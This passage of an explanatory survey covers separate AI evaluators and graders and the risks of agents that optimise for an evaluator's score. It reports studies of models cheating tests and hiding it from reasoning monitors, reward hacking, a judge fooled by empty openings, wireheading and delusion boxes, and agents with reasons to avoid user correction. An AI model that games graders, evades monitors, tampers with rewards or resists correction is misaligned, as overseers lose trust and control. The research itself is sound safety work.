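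Khullar and colleagues compare this effect to well-known biases in people. Commitment bias leads people to keep investing in a failing plan because they started it, and choice-supportive bias makes them remember their choices as better than the alternatives they rejected. The comparison covers only behaviour, because the researchers don't know what causes the effect inside the models. Their tests used short, simple exchanges, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an agent that has worked for hours.

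A shortage of evidence can't explain this result, because GPT-5 had at least as much evidence in the old conversation as in the new one but used it less well. Starting a new conversation easily corrects that kind of error without a second model. But it can't supply knowledge the model lacks or correct a misunderstanding the model would repeat.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Prithvi Rajasekaran turned this idea into a working system at Anthropic after noticing that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could easily see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks polished or generic.

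In the first experiment, one agent generated web pages and a separate agent evaluated them. Both received the same four criteria: overall design quality, originality, technical craft and ease of use. Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on the others. He also calibrated the evaluator with examples of scored designs. In each of 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator explored the page in a browser and wrote a critique, and the generator then tried again.

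Scores generally rose before levelling off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also shaped the designs in unexpected ways. For instance, a phrase about "museum quality" made them look more alike.

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator and evaluator then build and test the application as described earlier. In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each received a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much to run. It planned 16 features, and its games were playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

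The separate evaluator was also a language model, and Rajasekaran found that it was still inclined to be generous towards text and code from language models. In early runs it found real problems, decided they weren't very important, and approved the work. It also tended to test the obvious features and skip the unusual cases where subtler bugs were.

Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator by reading its logs, finding judgments that seemed wrong, and rewriting its instructions to prevent them. After several rounds, it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. That is a practical reason to separate the two, even if they started out equally lenient, because a designer can tell an evaluator to look for faults without making the generator hesitant.

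The evaluator's value also depended on the generator. Rajasekaran began with Claude Opus 4.5, which was working near the limit of its abilities on these applications, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. With the more capable Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages and moved evaluation to the end. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone.

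The evaluator still helped with harder tasks. Opus 4.6 built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't capture sound. However, Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was much less useful for judging the music.

### A grader that starts fresh

Anthropic later added a similar arrangement to its service for running agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) announced a feature called "outcomes", in which the user writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work, and a separate grader checks the work against it. In Anthropic's tests, the feature raised success rates by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and by 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations.

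*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a grader that has the same model and tools as the writer but starts each review with only the rubric and the finished work. It can't see the writer's reasoning, which keeps it from accepting the writer's excuses but may also hide something useful. One way to weigh these effects is to run experiments that vary what an evaluator can see.

Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the feature with a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric lists seven topics and requires the grader to open every cited page and look for the exact quotation.

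1. The grader rejected the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges, the fees a station pays for its peak use of power, and because it cited a news article for a charging company's losses.
2. The writer added the missing figure and cited a document from the US financial regulator's website. The grader opened it, found that it was a press release filed with the regulator, and rejected the brief again.
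3. The writer found the figure in the company's annual report, and the grader passed the brief.

The whole process took just under 13 minutes. The second rejection depended on the rubric, which required an annual or quarterly report and ruled out press releases. Nowicki and Bhat warn, however, that graders by default fail by approving everything. If a rubric requires only that the brief cover demand charges, even a grader that starts fresh can find a paragraph on the subject and pass the brief without opening a source.

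### Critics inside modular agents

Other designs build a check into each step of an agent's work, and their creators have tested the designs without it. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) starts from the observation that models planning a route through a set of rooms often moved between rooms with no connecting door, although they could identify the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately.

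The Modular Agentic Planner assigns different jobs to separate GPT-4 calls. An Actor proposes moves, a Monitor rejects those that break the rules, a Predictor predicts each move's result, and an Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain. In a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs under strict rules, the planner solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 alone.

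When the researchers removed one part at a time, removing the Monitor did the most harm. Without it, 31% of the planner's moves were invalid, compared with none when they kept the Monitor and removed another part. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could catch its own errors when a separate call asked it only whether a move was legal. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and a short program could check the rules of this puzzle perfectly.

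Vohra and colleagues tested two checks on more recent models in October 2026. They started with ReAct, a common design in which one model reasons, acts and decides when it has finished. Their design, DeReAct, adds a Critic, which can block a command before it runs, and a Context Manager, which decides whether the task is complete. After each step, the Context Manager rewrites a summary of what the agent has established from the results of its actions, leaving out any reasoning that the results don't support. The agent can't stop until the summary contains enough evidence that it has finished.

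The researchers used GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and reasoning, and SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench's software problems. The table gives ReAct's single-attempt success rate and the change in percentage points with each addition.

| Task set and agent's model | ReAct | Critic only | Context Manager only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder | 34.9% | +0.7 | +4.9 | +6.5 |
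| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | +1.2 | +4.4 | +4.2 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder | 37.0% | +6.6 | −3.5 | +7.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | +2.4 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The two weaker models gained from both checks, although Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance. Opus gained almost nothing, which fits Rajasekaran's experience with tasks a model can already do well.

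Strict evaluation didn't always help. The Context Manager rejected about 93% of Qwen3-Coder's final answers on both GAIA and SWE-bench. Used on its own, it improved results on GAIA but worsened them on SWE-bench, where another model judged its summaries good in only 37% of sampled runs.

The evaluator's ability mattered too. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, managed the context for Opus on GAIA, Opus's success rate fell by 3 to 5 points. Using Opus for both jobs removed the loss. But Sonnet, a stronger model than Haiku, improved when Haiku did both checking jobs for it. A weaker evaluator can evidently help the agent it checks, but it can also lower the agent's success rate.

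The checks changed how Opus reached its answers even where it solved no more problems. On GAIA, the share of runs in which it admitted guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%, and the share with complete evidence rose from 61.3% to 69.7%. A user who must rely on an answer without knowing whether it is right may value that improvement.

### Extra computing, explicit criteria and other differences

These systems change several things at once, including the amount of computation, so their gains don't measure the effect of separation alone. When Vohra and colleagues added both checks to Qwen3-Coder on GAIA, the average cost of a run rose from $0.02 to $3.67, partly because some failing runs continued for up to 1,000 steps. The typical run went from 7 steps to 28. Three ordinary ReAct attempts would have cost about $0.06, and at least one of the three was right on 47.9% of the questions, compared with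 41.4% for a single attempt with both checks. To benefit from the extra attempts, though, the agent would need some form of evaluator to pick the right answer.

Mondal and colleagues partly address this objection. They compared their planner with a debate among several copies of GPT-4 that all had the same task, and the planner did better on the Tower of Hanoi. Extra calls to the model weren't enough by themselves to match it, although the two methods didn't use equal amounts of computing.

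Explicit criteria are another difference between these setups and self-grading. In Rajasekaran's design experiment, the generator's first pages were better with the criteria than without them, even before the evaluator had given any feedback. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the generator what good work was. The Managed Agents feature also combines a rubric with repeated attempts, limited to three rounds by default and twenty at most, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*. A fair test would give a self-grading agent the same rubric and number of attempts.

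The evaluators often also had new evidence. Rajasekaran's evaluator clicked through the running application, and Nowicki and Bhat's opened the cited pages. A generator that did the same before handing in its work might have found many of the same faults. Nowicki and Bhat reply that a writer tends not to reopen a page it has already cited, while the grader has to open it. If so, a separate evaluator is useful partly because it ensures that the check happens.

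The experiment by Khullar and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of separating the evaluator, because it kept the model and the patches the same and changed where the patch appeared in the conversation. It shows that an evaluator can be more accurate simply because it starts fresh, without new evidence or a second model. But the experiment measured only the ratings, so it doesn't show how much the code would have improved if GPT-5 had acted on them.

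## The case against an agent that works for an evaluator's score

The web designs and research briefs described above improved because one model kept revising its work until another approved it. But an agent can also win approval with bad work that the evaluator happens to rate highly. In a series of essays in late 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent whose goal is a high score will look for such work and, if it is clever enough, find it.

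Turner's standard example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training works perfectly, so the actor seeks plans with a high predicted number of diamonds, exactly as its designers trained it to. A plan that makes many diamonds would meet that goal, but so would a plan that makes none and has some feature that leads the grader to predict many. If the grader gives the useless plan a higher score, the actor prefers it.

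Turner calls this grader-optimization. It is a different problem from tampering, because the actor doesn't have to break into the grader or alter its code. For example, the grading rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would have rated the plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but an actor could still search for the plan that would have misled him most.

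### The two children

*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, the third of Turner's essays, returns to a story about a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can give him one of two motives. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. "Value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother. As he gets to know her better, he adds her crush on the gym teacher to the model, and plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly higher ratings. He spends more time there and less on his work. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that drawing certain meaningless scribbles on a blackboard gets a rating of 10 million from his model of her, compared with 8 or 9 for a good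 day's work. Value-child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because he values hard work and drawing them isn't hard work.

Turner denies that evaluation-child's goal is just slightly inaccurate. Two people obsessed with diamonds might prefer different colors, one pink and the other white, and both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But an agent that wanted high estimates of its diamond production might make none.

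The argument doesn't apply to most uses of an evaluator. Turner exempts scores used only to train an agent. If a programmer rewards an agent each time it touches a diamond, the reward changes how the agent behaves later, but the agent may come to want diamonds and never think about the reward. Turner also exempts ordinary choices between a few plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is grading plans, but their ultimate goal isn't a high grade.

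Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain appeared earlier, commented on the essays that nearly every planner has one part that suggests plans and another that rates them, but that far fewer agents represent their own evaluator in their picture of the world and aim for a high rating from it. A hedonist who plans only for pleasant feelings is a human example of the second kind. Turner replied that he couldn't find any disagreement between them, and later clarified that he objects to agents that mainly or only pursue the evaluator's output.

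### How choosing the best score favours errors

An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one that the evaluator has overrated, and the tendency grows with the number of plans it compares. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It makes weighing five plans safer than searching through every possible plan.

Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the evaluator's scores are pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score averages about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. Searching more plans raises the winning score, even though every plan is worthless.

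Real plans differ in value. If the true values and the errors are independent and both normal, the expected true value v of a plan with score s is

E[v | s] = s × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²),

where σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of the values and the errors. If the values vary as much as the errors, half the winning score is real. The best of 100 plans then scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8. The agent gets half of what the score promised, but it still does much better than it would by choosing at random. Even if the errors vary three times as much as the values, a tenth of the score is real and a wider search still helps a little.

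Heavy-tailed errors, rather than the optimizer's curse alone, make a wide search harmful. Errors are heavy-tailed when enormous ones are rare but not astronomically rare. When both values and errors are normally distributed, a plan that scores 10 is probably worth about 5 and overrated by about 5, because a fairly high value and a fairly large error are far more likely together than a value or an error of 10 on its own. When errors are heavy-tailed, a plan that scores 10 is more likely to be an ordinary plan with a huge error.

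The last column of this table adds a simple version of such errors. On average, one plan in a thousand is a trick that is worth nothing but scores 20.

| Plans compared | Average best score if all plans are worthless | Average true value of the winner, normal errors | Average true value of the winner, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
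| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The tricks hardly matter when the agent considers 10 plans, but among 10,000 it will almost certainly find at least one, and it chooses a trick whenever it finds one. The example assumes that the agent finds tricks only by chance. Turner's actor would be looking for them, so it might need to consider far fewer than 10,000 plans.

An agent that knows how noisy its evaluator is can correct the scores with the formula above. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. If a plan scores 3 and its errors also have a standard deviation of 1, its expected value is 1.5. If another plan scores 4 but its errors have a standard deviation of 2, its expected value is 0.8, so the agent should choose the plan with the lower score. Turner objects that the correction depends on good estimates of the noise, and that a wide search will find the plans for which those estimates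 are wrong. In the table's last column, an agent that assumed normal errors would cut the trick's score from 20 to 10 and still choose it.

One commenter on the essays suggested getting better estimates by comparing an agent's judgment of a plan before acting with its judgment afterward. For example, someone might be convinced by a friend that they will like coffee, then find it disgusting at the first sip. Over many decisions, an agent could learn how much it tends to overrate the plans it picks.

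But the agent gets the second judgment only after it has acted, which may be too late. Hindsight can also be wrong, and an agent that works for approval after the fact has a reason to produce results that merely look good. Some researchers therefore prefer to have people approve an action based on its predicted results, before the agent takes it.

### Experiments with imperfect evaluators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a language model for a proxy score affects its true score. They needed far more judgments than people could provide, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy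 score or by using reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true score at first rose with the proxy score but eventually fell as they optimized harder.

For the sampling method, the true score's change from its starting point closely followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For the best of n samples, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

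With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83, and keeping the best of 150 gives 1.00. Keeping the best of 10,000 gives only 0.81, slightly worse than with 10, even though their proxy score is higher. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data generally did better.

The sampling result shows that an evaluator's errors can do harm even when no agent is pursuing a high score. The language model wrote its answers as usual, and a program picked one. Turner's exemption for training is narrower than it may sound, because training on a flawed score can also produce bad behaviour even if the agent never makes the score its goal. For example, the policy in *Unlocking the Critic* that lost its early gain learned only from a frozen critic's score.

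An agent can also learn to hide the behavior an evaluator is meant to catch. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat the tests, for instance by making the program exit before they ran. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught 95% of the main types of cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. The researchers then made the first monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed it.

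The evaluation organisation METR found in June 2025 that models also exploit the scoring of a single task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, it reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research-engineering tasks, compared with 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. The two sets differed in other ways too, but the result fits Turner's point that an actor is better at misleading a grader it understands.

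A model that exploits a scoring flaw might be pursuing the score, or it might be repeating habits that earned rewards in training. OpenAI designed a test of whether a model sides with the grader. Researchers train the model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while some authority prefers ordinary loops. The authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a less prominent control, a fictional EU regulation. The model can't use both for the same list, so its code indicates whose preference it follows. Without an opposing authority, a model might use more list comprehensions just because the documents had drawn attention to them.

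### Improving the evaluator

Byrnes thought Turner's argument worked best against a simple grader that never changes, looks only at a plan's consequences and has to rate a huge range of strange plans. A grader could instead become more sophisticated as the agent's range of plans grows. It could also mark a plan down for resembling a known way of fooling people, regardless of the plan's apparent consequences.

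Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a repair of this kind in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. In a training run they had observed, a language model judged whether another model's answers matched the correct ones. The run collapsed when the model in training stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge often accepted as correct. The researchers added 20,000 openings with no solution, all labelled wrong, to a set of 160,000 training examples for judges. A judge trained on the larger set almost never accepted such openings.

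The researchers already knew about this trick when they trained the new judge. Turner doubted that designers could find enough of the other tricks in time. He gave about a 95% chance that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about a 90% chance even if the grader was somewhat smarter. These are one researcher's forecasts. His reason for them was that we can't assume checking a plan is easier than producing it when the planner knows how the checker works and designs its plans to mislead it.

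### Values that guide the search

Turner's alternative relies on an unusual account of values, in which a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations (*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*). A person's love of candy might consist of a few thousand small rules. One makes them reach for candy when they see it, another makes them plan to get some when they're hungry, and a third makes their mouth water when they hear the word. If the third rule disappeared, the person would still love candy. Turner concludes that values don't have to be perfect, whereas a grader has to withstand an actor looking for the grader's worst mistake.

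On this account, values steer the agent's planning but are not what the agent tries to maximize. Turner imagines value-child arriving at school and finding his friends talking about the video game Fortnite. The child predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it during maths, so he finds an excuse to leave. He does this to make sure he works hard later, without ever looking for the plan he would rate as most hard-working.

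The same values influence what the agent thinks about. An agent that wants diamonds and understands its own mind could predict that searching through millions of bizarre plans would eventually turn up one that fooled it. Being fooled would mean fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to work on its manufacturing methods instead. Turner accepts that the agent could still misjudge a plan, but it wouldn't be trying to find plans that fooled it.

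Turner's rough code sketch of such an agent includes an evaluator. The agent starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes. A world model predicts the consequences of each change, a "diamond shard" scores them, and the agent adopts the first change that raises the score. Scoring is therefore still separate from choosing, and the agent still prefers higher scores. Turner argues that it differs from the grader-optimizer because it uses the score to get diamonds and would avoid a search that it expected to corrupt the score.

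One commenter argued that this describes only immature agents. Suppose value-child has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. The habits he formed in a classroom no longer help, but he can still make "working hard" an explicit goal and plan around new distractions. Once he has stated the goal, though, he can maximize it, and the statement may leave out something the habits protected. The commenter expected a superintelligent agent to turn all its values into a single utility function, which could differ a lot from its original values.

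A second commenter answered that value-child's existing values would also guide the decision to adopt an explicit goal. Few children who care about being a good friend stop caring when they later study moral philosophy. That is some evidence about people, though the first commenter could reply that no person has ever had the power to finish the process.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that an agent working for approval has a reason to trick its evaluator. But he objected that Turner hadn't compared this danger with the corresponding one in his own proposal, which is that whoever instils the agent's values can get them wrong. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for it, the agent may learn to value pictures of diamonds. If the trainer rewards thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may later fill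 the universe with quartz. In Turner's story, the mother might produce an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Shah also questioned how much safety an agent gains by considering only two or three plans, because those plans aren't random and the process that produced them may already have favoured the wrong thing. Byrnes made the related point that an agent with mistaken values has no internal conflict but still conflicts with the programmer who wanted something else.

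Turner replied that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, but a single plan that the grader badly overrates, among all possible plans, can ruin a grader-optimizer. Shah answered that a grader can also make mistakes, as long as the particular agent it evaluates can't exploit them. He added that a grader has an advantage when people are unsure whether they want diamonds or sapphires, because it can favour plans that help them decide, whereas a trainer who instils a value has to choose beforehand what to reward.

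Another participant pointed out that an agent built to please a grader can go wrong in more ways. Its designers need both a good grader and an actor with the intended motive, and even if they get both, the actor still has a reason to exploit the grader. Shah thought the size of the problems mattered more than their number, but no one in the discussion offered measurements of their size.

Shah's objection weakens Turner's claim that designers should stop building agents whose goal is a high score from a grader, because the alternative may fail just as badly. But an agent with that goal still has a reason to mislead the grader, as Shah accepted. He thought it unclear which design was better, and expected most AI systems in the near future to pursue goals directly anyway.

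Both of them wanted to keep evaluators in training. A participant in the discussion gave the example of teaching an agent to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. People judge the agent's attempts, and training on their judgments can produce an agent that does backflips and no longer needs anyone's approval. Shah wanted better evaluation methods for much the same purpose, including detecting when an agent has learned a value subtly different from the intended one.

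## The middle position: an evaluator built into planning

Turner's alternative to an agent that works for a high score still contained an evaluator that scored plans. The danger depends on how the agent uses the evaluator. The agent can predict the score the evaluator will give later and try to make it large, or it can run the evaluator now on each future it imagines and pick the one that scores best.

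In the shop, the evaluator might be a short program that subtracts 1 point for each leftover unit and 4 for each missing one. An agent that tries to raise the program's output can benefit from anything that raises it, including an edit to the program. If the agent instead runs the program on imagined futures, it uses the current version to score a week in which it edits the program and leaves the shelves empty. That week loses at least 40 points, so the plan scores very poorly.

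### Two formulas

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, drew this contrast for agents that know the world only through their observations. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations up to a final step m, and let P(h | past, a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a at the present step k. A reward maximizer chooses the action with the highest

Σ P(h | past, a) × (r_k + … + r_m),

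where the r's are the rewards it would receive in that history. An observation-utility maximizer chooses the action with the highest

Σ P(h | past, a) × U(h),

where U is a utility function that rates whole histories. Both sums run over all possible histories.

The two agents can make identical forecasts, since only the last factor differs. Rewards are events in the history, so an action can change them. U isn't one of these events, and the agent that uses it applies the same U to every history it imagines, including those in which somebody edits the file where U is stored.

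Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is large" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" is about the name. A reward maximizer tries to get a large number out of whatever function is in its evaluation module, whereas an observation-utility maximizer uses the function that is there now.

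The second formula doesn't guarantee much by itself, because whether the agent behaves well depends on the choice of U. If U adds up the reward entries in a history, the two agents are the same. Dewey also pointed out that any possible agent fits the formula if U is 1 for histories in which each action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others.

### Three designs for the shop

Suppose the shop's agent sees the shop only through a ledger of stock and sales. It can order 20 units, rewrite the scoring rule so that every week scores 100, or install a filter that makes the ledger show no leftovers or shortages. The table gives the score each design predicts for one week.

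| Design | Tamper with nothing | Rewrite the rule | Falsify the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | −7 | 100 | 0 |
| Applies its present rule to the ledger | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Applies its present rule to the modelled shop | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The reward maximizer gains from either trick. Rewriting the rule is the classic case of wireheading, a term that goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre and forgot to eat.

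An agent that applies its present rule to the ledger gains nothing from a new rule, and if it looks further ahead, it has a reason to refuse one. Under the new rule, next week's agent would earn 100 for any order, so it might choose at random between 10 and 20 units. That would cost 9.5 a week on average by the present rule, instead of 7. But the agent still installs the filter, because the falsified ledger contains no leftovers for the present rule to charge for.

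The agent that scores the modelled shop predicts that the ledger will look perfect and that ten units will still be on the shelf in an ordinary week. The filter therefore doesn't improve its score, and over a longer period lowers it. Suppose demand stays the same for two weeks at a time. With an unfiltered ledger, the agent learns the demand in the first week and orders exactly the right amount in the second, for an expected total of −7. With the filter, it has to order 20 again without knowing the demand, and the expected total is −14.

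This approach depends on the model. If the model has learned to predict only ledger entries, it may represent a clean ledger and an empty stockroom as the same thing, in which case the agent will still install the filter.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a general form of the ledger problem. They gave idealized agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them, and asked which kinds of agent would use it.

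Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes reward can set the box to show 1 forever. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

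p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, it is enough for the agent to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, about 91% is enough. An agent that explores its surroundings can reach either level of confidence.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations also uses the box, to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that earns utility by predicting its next observation uses the box to make its observations perfectly predictable. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, because it is designed to seek observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and the ones it fabricates rule out very few.

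Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximizer to a drug user, except that its thinking is unimpaired. It needs to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else accurately, which makes it more dangerous than an agent that blinds itself. In a simplified setting where the world can also alter the agent's program, they argue that the ideal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once its reward is fixed at the maximum, it can lose that reward only if something changes or replaces the agent.

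The same point complicates the case for giving an evaluator its own source of information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that shares its sensors with the reward function loses information it needs if it corrupts them. Separate sensors remove that deterrent. If the shop's agent maximized reward and could see the shelves through a camera while the scoring program read only the ledger, it could falsify the ledger and still know exactly what was in stock.

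### Utility over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) answered Ring and Orseau with an agent like the shop's third design. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the modelled environment. Hibbard gives the example of two dogs in the kitchen, where their owner can't see or hear them. The owner cares whether the dogs are happy and uses a mental model, shaped by earlier observations, to judge that they are. A film showing happy dogs wouldn't change that judgment, because the owner's model represents the film as make-believe.

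In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a switch in the environment stays on or off for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it keeps watching, it can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone.

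That reason disappears if the agent can already predict its world perfectly. Hibbard notes that such an agent places no extra value on further observation. It still gains nothing from a delusion, but it has no reason to avoid one.

Hibbard also proved that an agent that chooses actions using its current utility function won't replace that function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. For the delusion box, he gives the two examples and a general explanation, but no proof that covers all agents of this kind.

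The designer also has to specify the utility function before the agent has learned the model it refers to. If the function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, the learned model must contain something that corresponds to John Smith and to health, and it may not. The model must be accurate too, though Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* plays this down as an objection. An agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by using a delusion box, just as a person might be hurt by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

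Even a correct model can cause problems if its internal encoding changes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and a later one as (0.1, 0.9). A reward rule based directly on those numbers would reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

### When the present rule is wrong

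An agent that protects its present rule will protect it even if the rule is mistaken. Suppose someone has entered the cost of a missing unit as 2 instead of 4, so the agent orders 10. The owner plans to correct the entry on Monday, and the agent will then order 20 next week. By the present rule, that change will raise the average weekly cost from 6 to 7, so the agent has a reason to stop the owner from making the correction.

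Everitt and colleagues analyzed a similar case in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The researchers derived what an ideal agent of each type would do.

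| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its present rule, and foresees that a new rule would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges by its present rule, and plans as if that rule would govern all its later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
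| Treats what the user wants as an unknown fact, and trusts the user's correction | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row lets itself be corrected because it falsely assumes that a new rule would not change how it acts, so it has no reason to prevent or seek one. This can make its behavior inconsistent. It may spend a while pushing rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between this design and the one in the second row depends on whether it is more important to let the user change the rule or to protect the rule from accidents. Their results also depend on several assumptions, including that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the rule, for example, an agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

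Judging only by present values can also leave an agent with no reason to learn better ones. The essay *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function that favours going to the home and one that favours going to the workplace, and it can find out where the customer is at a small loss of utility. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. Either destination is worth 0.5 by the drone's present values, even after it checks, so checking appears to lose 0.1 for nothing. Checking is worth 0.9 by the values the drone would have afterwards.

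Dewey's version of value learning avoids the mistake by rating each possible history with the utility functions that would be probable in that history. In symbols, U(h) becomes

Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

summed over the candidate utility functions. The drone then expects 0.9 from checking and 0.5 from guessing, so it checks. For a sandwich there is a simpler repair, which is to give the drone the fixed rule "deliver to the customer" and treat the address as an ordinary unknown fact. The agent in the table's last row does the same with the user's wishes.

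But an agent that rates futures by the values it will have in them may try to steer those values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as 1 if it is the right thing to do. If the agent asks its programmers and has no idea what they will answer, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and expects only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses to ask.

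If the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", it expects a utility of 1 from asking, which leads to one cake, and 1.5 from not asking, which leaves its values evenly split. It therefore avoids the question. Armstrong proposes a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, which requires the agent's present confidence in each set of values to equal the confidence it expects to have later, whatever it does. An agent that knows it will be told "cake" must then already be confident that cake is right, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise the agent could still avoid a message such as "the right option is the harder one", which favours neither cake nor death in advance but would commit it to the less productive choice.

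Even then, an agent could behave badly to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user to find out what the user wants.

### The easy problem and the hard one

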